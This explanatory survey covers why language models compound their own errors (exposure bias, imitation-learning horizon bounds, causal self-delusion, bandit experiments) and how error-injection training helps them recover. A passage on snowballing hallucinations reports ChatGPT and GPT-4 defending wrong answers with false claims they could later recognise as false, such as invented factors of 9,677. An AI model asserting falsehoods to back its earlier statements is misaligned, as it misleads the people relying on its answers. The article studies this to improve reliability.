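# Training language models to recover from their own errors

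## How a language model comes to build on its own mistakes

Error recovery is a language model's ability to continue correctly after writing something wrong. A model that miscopies a number in the third line of a calculation may redo the line, or it may carry the wrong number through to a fluent but wrong answer. Ordinary training gives models little practice in correcting themselves because people mostly fix their text before they publish it. Training text therefore contains few mistakes followed by corrections, and none of the model's own mistakes. Researchers have tried to provide this practice with deliberately flawed training text, special tokens that delete output, a teacher's answers on the model's own drafts, and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

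### Prediction, generation and imitation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response r₁, r₂, …, r_L to a prompt p gives the probability of the whole response:

P(r₁, …, r_L | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(r_L | p, r₁, …, r_(L−1))

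*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes two procedures that are both called "next-token prediction". In training, the model receives the true text up to some point, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the true next token. This procedure is called teacher forcing, and the model's own predictions never enter the context. In generation, there is no true text, so the model samples a token, a program appends it to the context, and the model predicts the next token from the longer context. After a page of output, nearly all of the context is the model's own output.

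Most of the theory of error recovery comes from robotics and control, and it applies to language models once its terms are translated. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) treats the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, so a language model is a policy. The people who wrote the training text are the demonstrators, and learning to predict their next token is imitation learning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) classes next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which a learner fits an expert's recorded actions.

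### The kinds of training

Pretraining is imitation training on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training with the same objective on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually prompts paired with good responses.

On-policy data are outputs sampled from the current version of the model. All other data are off-policy, including human text, another model's text and samples from an older version of the same model. A batch of on-policy samples therefore becomes off-policy as training changes the model.

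In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, some procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. The reward may come from a program that checks a final answer, or from a second model that predicts human preferences. Nobody has to demonstrate the right output, as long as the model's outputs can be scored.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the trained policy π moves away from a fixed reference model π_ref, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

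### Distribution shift and compounding error

Distribution shift is the gap between the contexts a model was trained on and those that its own outputs lead it into. Language researchers often call this problem exposure bias. The standard illustration is a car that learned to steer from recordings of a competent driver. A small error takes the car towards the verge, where the driver never went, so the recordings contain no example of how to steer back.

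For text, Cundy and Ermon trace the gap to the training objective. Maximum likelihood, the usual objective, weights each sequence by its frequency in the data. A context that never appears in the data adds nothing to the loss, so training leaves the model's behaviour there essentially undetermined. What the model writes after an unusual mistake depends on how well it generalises from contexts without the mistake.

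The simplest way to estimate the risk of error is to suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. A run of L steps is then free of error with probability (1 − ε)^L. If ε is 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 63% in 100 steps and about 87% in 200. Yann LeCun used an argument of this form in 2023 to claim that models that generate token by token are doomed on long outputs.

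That conclusion depends on assumptions that real text does not satisfy. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version assumes a single correct response, so any departure from it counts as failure, but most prompts allow many good answers. They also point out that the calculation assumes a good next-token predictor that errs only 1% of the time on correct contexts, so a separate program that checks the output and backtracks could correct its mistakes.

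*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), by Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, disputes the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they argue that errors on the other tokens seldom matter. If only 9 tokens in a 100-token run can go seriously wrong, each with probability 1%, the run has a 91% chance of avoiding a serious error, instead of 37%. But if the share of critical tokens stays constant, this chance still decays exponentially with length, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of critical tokens has to grow more slowly than the text, which the paper offers as a hypothesis. The paper synthesizes other people's results and does not fit a curve of its own.

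Evidence on whether the error rate stays constant over a run comes from AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks could be explained by a fixed chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Ord has since withdrawn this hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible survival curve. The curve's shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when the rate declines, and it was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones, than a constant rate would predict. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce a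 similar curve, so the decline may not come from agents repairing their errors.

The error rate may also rise from step to step, because errors stay in the context and may make further errors more likely. Researchers have measured this tendency and call it self-conditioning. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough model in which the failure rate at each step is q, the rate on a clean context, plus a coefficient c times the sum of the failure probabilities of all earlier steps. The rate at step t is then about q(1 + c)^(t−1). If q and c are both 1%, it climbs from 1% at the first step to about 2.7% at the hundredth. These values are illustrative, because the paper does not fit the model to data. The approximation also fails once the predicted probabilities approach one.

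### How errors grow with the length of the task

In imitation-learning theory, the total loss over a run is a more useful measure than whether any error occurs. The theory describes how that loss grows with the horizon T, the number of steps in the task. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic result for plain imitation. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on states that the expert visits, and each step's loss is between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by an amount on the order of T²ε. The growth is quadratic in T because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and may spoil all the steps that remain.

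In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduce DAgger, an algorithm that trains the learner on the states it visits itself, with the expert supplying the right action there. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

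The proof compares two runs. In one, the learner hands control to the expert after t steps, and in the other it keeps control for one more step. The runs differ in expected cost only if the learner's extra action differs from the expert's. This happens with probability ε on average, and adds at most u to the expected cost. Adding up T such comparisons gives a bound of uTε.

How fast the bound grows then depends on u. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, and doubling the length of the task doubles the bound. When a single mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows quadratically again even though the learner trained on its own states. In this theory, on-policy data help to the extent that the expert can show the learner how to recover.

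For a decade the contrast between T² and T was the main theoretical case against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened it considerably. They analyse the logarithmic loss that language models minimise in practice. Suppose a deterministic expert supplies n demonstrations, the learner chooses from a finite class Π of policies that includes the expert's, and the total reward lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then falls short of the expert by no more than

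8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

T does not appear in the bound. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. Earlier theory had guaranteed linear growth only for learners with access to the expert during training.

The gain comes from analyzing whole runs. A learner and a deterministic expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no error. This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per step as given however long the task is. Under the logarithmic loss, longer demonstrations also provide more information about a policy that uses the same parameters at every step.

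Transformers meet the assumption that parameters are shared across steps, but human writers are far from deterministic. For experts who act at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the horizon when rewards accrue at each step. Querying the expert during training does not remove that growth in the worst case. If a single bounded score covers the whole output, the number needed again does not depend on the horizon, but the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n for n demonstrations.

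Their experiments follow the same pattern. Models trained to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari player did no worse over longer episodes. On a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, the model fell further short of the expert as sequences got longer, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

Realizability, the condition that the policy class contains the expert, is the hardest assumption to defend for a model of all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases without it in which some available model lies within ε² of the demonstrator in squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, here over whole sequences. In these cases, next-token prediction produces a model whose squared distance from the demonstrator is of order ε² times the sequence length. Any objective that adds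 up a loss for each token has a similar limitation, and their proof extends to the objectives of on-policy imitation. A known statistical method avoids the limitation but requires too much computation to be practical.

So the horizon bounds do not settle whether plain imitation fails on long text. Foster and colleagues also give an example that bears more directly on recovery. In their two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the right correction at the second step is easy to learn. A learner limited to recorded demonstrations has to master the complicated rule. One that can query the expert can give up on the first step and learn the correction instead, from very few episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows how learning to correct an error can make up for not learning to avoid it.

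### What a repair rate does

A model with two states makes the value of repair easy to compute. At each step a text is either on track or off track. A text on track goes off with probability e, and a text off track returns with probability r. If x is the share of texts off track now, the share one step later is

x(1 − r) + (1 − x)e

and it settles where the flow out equals the flow in, at e/(e + r). With errors at 1% a step and no repair, the share tends to 100%. If 20% of the texts off track recover at each step, it settles at 0.01/0.21, or about 5%.

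| Steps | No repair | 1% repaired each step | 20% repaired each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 4.8% |

With a 1% error rate and no repair, a text spends an average of about 37 of its first 100 steps off track. Halving the error rate to 0.5% reduces that to about 22, while adding the 20% repair rate instead reduces it to fewer than 5. Better accuracy alone delays the drift, but any steady rate of repair limits how large it can get.

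Real models can repair some of their errors, even without training aimed at it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had a small transformer continue either real Wikipedia text or text it had generated itself. On BLEU, which scores overlap with reference text, the ratio between the two conditions stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. Openings with shuffled words did more harm, and the ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.10 as they grew longer. Scores like these measure whether a passage reads like Wikipedia, so a passage that repeated an earlier wrong date would score almost as well as one that didn't.

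Reasoning problems give a stricter test, because a wrong intermediate number usually makes the final answer wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments with errors planted in models' mathematical working. Every model sometimes recovered, including those whose developers had not advertised training them to self-correct, but all except the reasoning model R1 recovered too rarely to avoid a meaningful loss of accuracy.

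### Unfamiliar territory and false conclusions

The two-state model doesn't explain why a text that has gone off track stays there. One explanation is distribution shift, where the context is unlike anything in the training data and the language model hasn't learned a good way to continue from it.

A model can also go wrong in an ordinary-looking context by drawing a false conclusion from its own output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its example, an imagined fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then takes its own statement as evidence that they are. The same statement would be good evidence in a transcript of human staff, because they would have seen the menu.

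More demonstrations can help with distribution shift because they cover more contexts and lower the error rate, so the model strays less often and less far. They don't help the assistant without a menu. In each new transcript, a well-informed employee describes the menu correctly, so the model keeps learning that what staff say about the menu is true and keeps treating its own guesses as true.

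## When a model treats its own output as evidence

Ortega and colleagues trace the fast-food assistant's mistake to a failure to distinguish its own choices from an expert's. An expert's choice can show what the expert knows, while the model's own choice gives it no new information. Imitation training teaches the model to treat both as the same kind of evidence.

### Observing and intervening

Causal inference has a notation for this difference, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) introduces with the example of a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects both how much it rains and how long the sprinkler runs. If the sprinkler runs mostly in the dry months, a passer-by who sees it running can infer that there has probably been little rain. But a farmer who turns it on as an experiment learns nothing about the rain, because the season didn't affect that decision.

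P(rain | sprinkler on) is the probability of rain given that someone has seen the sprinkler running. P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) is the probability of rain when someone has turned the sprinkler on from outside the usual process. This kind of action is an intervention, written do(a), and it carries no evidence about the action's usual causes. To compute its effects, Kaddour and colleagues write the joint probability of all the variables as a product of each variable's probability given its causes, then delete the factor that links the sprinkler to the season. The other factors stay, so someone who turns the sprinkler on can still predict that the pavement will get slippery.

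### The prize-or-frog problem

In the smallest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize. An expert who knows θ always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened, a, and what was inside, but the records leave out θ. This makes θ a latent variable, which the expert acted on but the model cannot see.

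The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. It gives each box a probability of ½ beforehand. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives the location of the prize:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / [P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) P(θ = 2)]

= (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

So P(prize | a = 1) = 1, and this prediction comes true every time the expert plays.

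When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it samples a box from its own 50–50 prediction and gets, say, box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, the same calculation leads it to predict a prize with certainty. It would have been equally certain about box 2, but in half of all games it finds a frog.

The expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there, whereas the model had a probability of ½ of opening it wherever the prize was. With that number in place of the expert's, Bayes' rule becomes

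P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

and the chance of a prize is

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The choice has taught the model nothing, which is correct.

The same comparison works once the box is open and the model has seen the outcome o. The two ways of updating differ by a single term (the sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one"):

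P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The term that drops out, P(a | θ), is the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The term is evidence about θ when the expert acts, but keeping it when the model acts produces self-delusion. The term for the outcome stays in both lines, so the model can still learn from the consequences of its actions. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers avoid the mistake by convention, because they treat an action as a setting they choose and never assign it a probability.

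Dropping the term is right only because the prize was in place before anyone chose. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the choice would determine where the prize was, and do(a) would give certainty too. A model writing a short story is in that position. Once it has named the heroine Anna, her name is Anna, and it should keep treating that as a fact. Self-delusion affects only statements about things that were already fixed before the model made the statement. The expert's records would look the same whether the prize was there beforehand or appeared when the box was opened, so a model can't tell from them alone which calculation to use.

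### A bandit with five arms

In the prize-or-frog problem, opening the box ends the uncertainty. The delusion lasts longer when results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. In their version, one of five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the other four with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best, pulls it with probability 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The model has to imitate this expert for 20 rounds without knowing the best arm.

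These numbers determine how far one pull should move the model's probabilities. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1). A reward is three times as likely if the pulled arm is the best one, and a miss is three times as likely if it isn't. Multiplying these ratios gives the change in the odds on the pulled arm, compared with any one of the others:

| Result of the pull | Model conditions on its choice | Model treats its choice as an intervention |
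|---|---|---|
| Reward | 18 to 1 in favour | 3 to 1 in favour |
| No reward | 2 to 1 in favour | 3 to 1 against |

A model that conditions on its own choices therefore raises its estimate of an arm even after a pull that earns no reward. If it starts by giving each arm a 20% probability of being the best, then pulls one arm five times without reward, it ends up giving that arm an 89% probability. If it treats its choices as interventions instead, the probability falls to 0.1%.

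The paper shows three sample runs for each method, with the best arm labelled 1. Under conditioning, one run settled on arm 3 and pulled it 19 times for 5 rewards, another pulled arm 2 in 14 of its 20 rounds, and the remaining run found arm 1. Under intervention, all three runs tried several arms and were mostly pulling arm 1 by the end.

Six runs are too few to measure how often either method fails. Some are also too uniform to fit the printed rule. A model that imitates an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time should never pull any arm with a probability above 60%. The 18 identical pulls in the arm 3 run would then have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, so the runs probably used a sharper rule for choosing actions than the printed one. The odds in the table are calculated from the stated probabilities and don't depend on the sample runs.

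Intervention leads to exploration because the model then, in effect, draws a candidate for the best arm from its current probabilities and does what the expert would do if that candidate were best. This is called Thompson sampling. An arm with a 30% chance of being best keeps getting pulled until its results rule it out, and under broad conditions the model's behaviour converges to the expert's.

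Language models also stick with early choices in text versions of the bandit. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek two arms that both paid out with probability 0.25. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds. With the least random sampling settings, the models chose the same arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of the runs, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of misses. Staying with one arm did not lower their expected reward, since the arms were equally good. Wang and colleagues also limited each answer to one token, so the models could not write out any reasoning before choosing.

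Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, filled the context with randomly chosen actions and repeated the last one up to 100 times. Gemma2 2B, a small model from Google, picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27B version did so only 14% of the time, but it still explored too little because it settled on the best of the few actions it had tried. When it had 20 actions to choose from, it tried fewer than half of them in 50 rounds.

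Schmied and colleagues suggest that the repetition is an artefact of supervised pretraining. A model would behave this way if it assumed that an expert had made the choices in its context, but also if it had a general tendency to copy repeated text. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

### From boxes to words

A conversation mixes the model's words and the user's in a single context. Ortega and colleagues work through a case with four words. A person writes x₁, the model writes x₂, the person writes x₃, and the model has to predict the next word. Here θ stands for anything that a human writer would have known or intended and that doesn't appear in the text. A model that reads all three words as human text in effect computes

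P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The term P(x₂ | θ, x₁) is the probability that a writer who knew θ would have written x₂. No such writer chose that word, so the term has to go:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The model's word still appears in the last term because the person's reply depends on it. A user's "yes" means little without the model's question. So the model has to keep reading its own words, but without inferring from them what a human writer must have known.

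A trained network learns the probabilities of the next token directly instead of calculating these products, and an ordinary token doesn't show who produced it. Marking each token's source would greatly increase the number of histories the model has to learn. Three binary symbols have 8 possible histories, or 64 if each symbol is also marked as an observation or an intervention, and human text supplies examples of only the original 8. Ortega and colleagues compare such a mark to the copy of each command that the brain's motor system sends to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

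*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a more everyday case. Someone asks a model about a research paper. The model is unsure who wrote it and guesses "Maxwell". That guess is then part of the context, and the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

Suppose ten people are equally likely to have written a paper, and people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time. If a person names Maxwell, a reader can reasonably raise the probability that Maxwell wrote it from 10% to 95%. The model's own guess gives no reason to move from 10%. A model that treats its guess as evidence will write the rest of its answer, including any account of Maxwell's other work, as though the probability were 95%.

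Douglas and colleagues also describe a related failure in which a model misjudges its own future choices. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they open with a diamond, so a model trained on those games and conditioned on winning opens with a heart two times out of three. It would have won every game by opening with a diamond, because it would then have picked two more. The paper calls this predictor-policy incoherence and distinguishes it from self-delusion, which concerns facts about the world that were settled before the model acted.

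### Snowballing hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether one false statement leads a model to make others that it would otherwise avoid. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

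ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a yes or no in the first token of more than 95% of their answers, before working through the problem. On average, ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%. Both then defended their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9,677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685. When shown its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%, so a lack of knowledge does not explain most of them.

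Self-delusion is one possible explanation. People who write that a number isn't prime have usually found a factor first, so their "no" is good evidence that a factor exists. A model that treats its own "no" as the same kind of evidence will go on to supply a factor. In the new session, the model has no earlier statement to support, so it only has to judge the multiplication.

Zhang and colleagues instead blame exposure bias (distribution shift). Their experiment doesn't show which account is right. The flight questions also don't fit a hidden-information account well, because the prompt lists every flight. GPT-4 still got 88% of them wrong, and it could identify the false claims behind 94% of those errors. One could count a human solver's unwritten working as the latent variable, but the model could recover that by doing the working itself, whereas it couldn't work out which box holds the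 prize.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, so that the models worked before answering, reduced average error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Snowballing persisted in the remaining errors. GPT-4 made 58 mistakes across the three sets and could identify the false claims behind 55 of them. Raising the randomness of sampling made almost no difference. Both models are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

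### When self-delusion can occur

The theory requires four conditions to hold together:

1. The demonstrators acted on a latent variable.
2. The model cannot see that variable or work it out from its context.
3. The model's outputs return to it as context, and it reads them as the demonstrator's.
4. Later observations do not settle what the variable was.

Ortega and colleagues state that the effect has limits. If there is no latent variable, conditioning and intervening give the same predictions, because θ is already known and a adds no information about it. Sometimes the context reveals the hidden fact, as a photograph of the menu in the prompt would for the fast-food assistant. They expect that in many domains the observations are informative enough to make the effect negligible.

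The more weight a model gives its own choice as evidence, the more informative the observations need to be to outweigh it. In the five-armed bandit, a miss counts 3 to 1 against an arm, which isn't enough to offset the 6 to 1 in its favour from the model's having chosen it. If the best arm paid out with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.05, a miss would count 19 to 1 against. A single miss would then cut the arm's probability of being best from 20% to about 7%, even for a model that conditions on its choices.

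Errors are harder to recover from in long answers, because a model can write dozens of factual statements before anyone replies. An agent that runs a program and reads the result can recover more easily, provided the result is relevant to what the agent had assumed.

This theory doesn't establish how common self-delusion is in practice. Ortega and colleagues reason from small probabilistic models, and Douglas and colleagues ran their experiments on small transformers and simple games. Their formal analysis also covers only a latent state that lasts a single step, while a human writer's knowledge affects a whole document.

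### Why scale and more demonstrations do not cure it

Suppose the expert in the prize-or-frog problem opens the right box only 90% of the time. The records now include every combination of box and content. In 1,000 games, about 900 end with a prize, so the model learns that opening a box yields a prize with probability 0.9. A million games would make that estimate more precise, but the true probability is still 0.5 when the model chooses the box itself.

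The training data isn't missing any situation, so distribution shift can't explain this error. The 0.9 figure is correct when the expert opens a box, and next-token training rewards the model for predicting it. A larger model with a lower loss gets closer to 0.9, not to 0.5. Ortega and colleagues state the general result that when demonstrators act on a latent variable, the bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has.

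Douglas and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the example of a trader who knows which way a stock is about to move. Every trade in the trader's records makes a profit, whether the trader bought or sold. A model trained on these records trades at random and predicts a profit each time. Training on more records from the same trader only makes the model more confident.

Recorded demonstrations also can't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistake. If the expert in a recording opens box 1 and the model, practising on it, opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because an expert chose box 2 there and the prize was probably in it. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which an expert who knows θ gives the right action after the model's own choices. They warn that adding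 the model's output to a web corpus and training on it as ordinary text would only confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on a model's own actions can remove the problem if the environment shows how those actions turned out.

Scale can still reduce the damage. A larger model knows more facts, so it has to guess less often. It may also get better at recognising when the person acting has no inside information. Someone trying out unfamiliar slot machines doesn't know which one is best, so their first pull is no evidence about θ and conditioning on it does no harm. The drop from 96% to 14% between the small and large Gemma2 models is consistent with the larger model making this distinction, but a weaker tendency to copy would produce the same drop.

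*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how false claims follow one another in long factual answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. The chance that a true claim was followed by a false one fell from 74% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 29% in the largest (8 billion). After a false claim, the chance that the next was also false was 1.08 times as high in the smallest model and 1.71 times as high in the largest, which works out to about 80% and 50%.

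The larger models were therefore more accurate in both situations, so the paper's opening statement that bigger models are less reliable goes too far. The relative effect of an earlier error did grow with scale. Part of this may come from subject matter, since false claims cluster on subjects the model knows little about. Chakrabarti found the same pattern when looking only at answers that mixed true and false claims, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a single answer can move from a familiar subject to an obscure one.

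To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities after a false claim. This cut later false claims by 35% to 74% in six models. Since the adjustment drew on the stronger model's knowledge, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tested model's own earlier statement. The experiments also ran with reasoning mode off, so they don't cover the kind of model that has recovered best from planted errors.

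## Training on text with inserted errors and corrections

The easiest way to give a model practice in correcting mistakes is to write mistakes and corrections into its training text. Researchers call this error injection. A program takes a correct solution, inserts a wrong step, adds a phrase or token that marks the step as wrong, and then continues with the correct step. The model trains on the altered solution by next-token prediction.

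*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent for this idea in self-driving. To reduce a system's drift out of its lane, its developers randomly shifted the camera's position during training and taught the system to steer back.

Whoever prepares the text has to decide whether to include the wrong step in the loss. Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the loss, so the model still reads them as context but isn't trained to write them.

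### One wrong sum, token by token

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with 1234 × 5678. The correct solution multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5, then adds up the shifted results. The first addition is 9872 + 86,380 = 96,252, where the leftmost column is 8 plus a carried 1, or 9. The injector changes that 9 to 10, giving 106,252. It then inserts "Ah! I made a mistake", repeats the addition correctly, and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged, including the final answer of 7,006,652.

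The loss for the whole solution is

−Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the wrong step and 1 for all the others. If every digit is one token, the altered part of the solution works like this:

| Tokens, in order | In the loss? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get | No | None |
| 1, 0, 6, 2, 5, 2 | No | None |
| Ah! | Yes | Makes an admission more likely after this wrong sum |
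| I made a mistake | Yes | Completes the phrase |
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get | Yes | Makes a second try at the same sum more likely |
| 9 | Yes | Makes the right first digit more likely, with the wrong one still in the context |
| 6, 2, 5, 2 | Yes | Completes the right sum |

After a correct sum, the next token is usually "Add", so a model can predict "Ah!" reliably only if it detects that 106252 is wrong. The digit 9 is harder to predict because the model has to redo the addition, even though copying the answer it has just read would be easier.

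### Pretraining on solutions full of errors

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested inserting errors into pretraining data, using computer-generated, school-style maths problems. One problem might ask how many backpacks a school has, given a chain of statements about film studios and dance studios. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small, so nearly all mistakes are in logic. Each sentence of a solution defines one quantity, which can be computed only after the quantities it depends on. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity too early.

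The injector imitates that mistake. At the start of each sentence, with a fixed probability, it inserts a false start, which names a quantity that the solver can't compute yet and ends with a special token that means "go back". After each false start, it inserts another with the same probability. At a rate of 50%, this averages one false start per sentence. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a higher error rate left room for fewer problems.

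Ye and colleagues trained models on a medium set of problems with up to 15 operations and a hard set with up to 21, then tested them on longer problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two columns for long problems come from the versions that state the question first, without masking.

| Rate of inserted errors | Medium set, 23 operations | Hard set, 32 operations | Average of all tests | Average with errors masked |
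|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 85.3 | 91.8 | – |
| 5% | 78.8 | 86.3 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 81.7 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 20% | 88.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 40% | 90.2 | 89.3 | 96.4 | – |
| 50% | 94.5 | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

On the 23-operation problems, training on text with a 50% error rate cut the share of wrong answers from 21.7% to 5.5%. Masking changed the averages by at most 0.2 points.

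Ye and colleagues use an example to explain why unmasked errors did so little harm. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. If half of all training steps begin with an error, each correct continuation has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours the most likely continuation will still choose a correct one. Models trained at the 20% rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. Models trained at the 50% rate went back two to four times, or less often with masking, but their solutions still contained almost no unnecessary steps.

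These gains may not come only from repairing errors. Every "go back" token also labels a quantity as not yet computable, and a model could learn from those labels to make fewer false starts. The accuracy figures do not separate the two effects.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

Ye and colleagues also looked for signs that a model trained only on correct solutions could detect errors. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, and fitted it by changing very few of the model's parameters. Just after the text named a quantity, the probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether that quantity could be computed next. They conclude that the ability to detect errors is almost present already in such a model.

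The probe did much worse on the model's real mistakes, detecting only about 60% of the cases where the model had just named a quantity too early. Most quantities in the test where the probe scored 99% were easy to judge. The model's own mistakes are harder to detect because they occur where the model has already misjudged what it can compute.

Detection alone also brought little improvement. In one experiment, a program used the probe to check each sentence and had the model rewrite any sentence that failed, with up to 10 rewrites per solution. Accuracy on the 23-operation medium problems rose from 78% to about 80%. A perfect detector did considerably better, probably because it caught the mistakes the probe missed. Pretraining on inserted errors raised accuracy to almost 95% on the same problems and needed no separate detector.

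### Adding the skill later

Pretraining is expensive, so a developer would rather teach a finished model to correct its errors. Ye and colleagues tried this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additions to them. They started with the model trained on error-free text and fine-tuned it on solutions with a 20% error rate.

Low-rank fine-tuning raised average accuracy only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.9% at best. The smallest low-rank version fell to 85.2% without masking and reached 90.5% with it. The finding that errors need no masking therefore applies to pretraining but not to light fine-tuning.

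Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, reached 96.9%, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. A model can learn to correct errors after pretraining if it gets enough data and all its weights can change. Ye and colleagues strongly discourage fine-tuning as a way to teach error correction, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that small updates don't suffice.

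### Cheap mistakes

In real text, writing a plausible step that is certain to be wrong requires some understanding of the solution. Ye and colleagues tested a shortcut that doesn't require this understanding. Their program takes the name of a quantity from a later sentence of the same solution, inserts it at the current position, and adds the "go back" token. Some of these insertions aren't actually mistakes, because the solver could already have computed the later quantity at that point.

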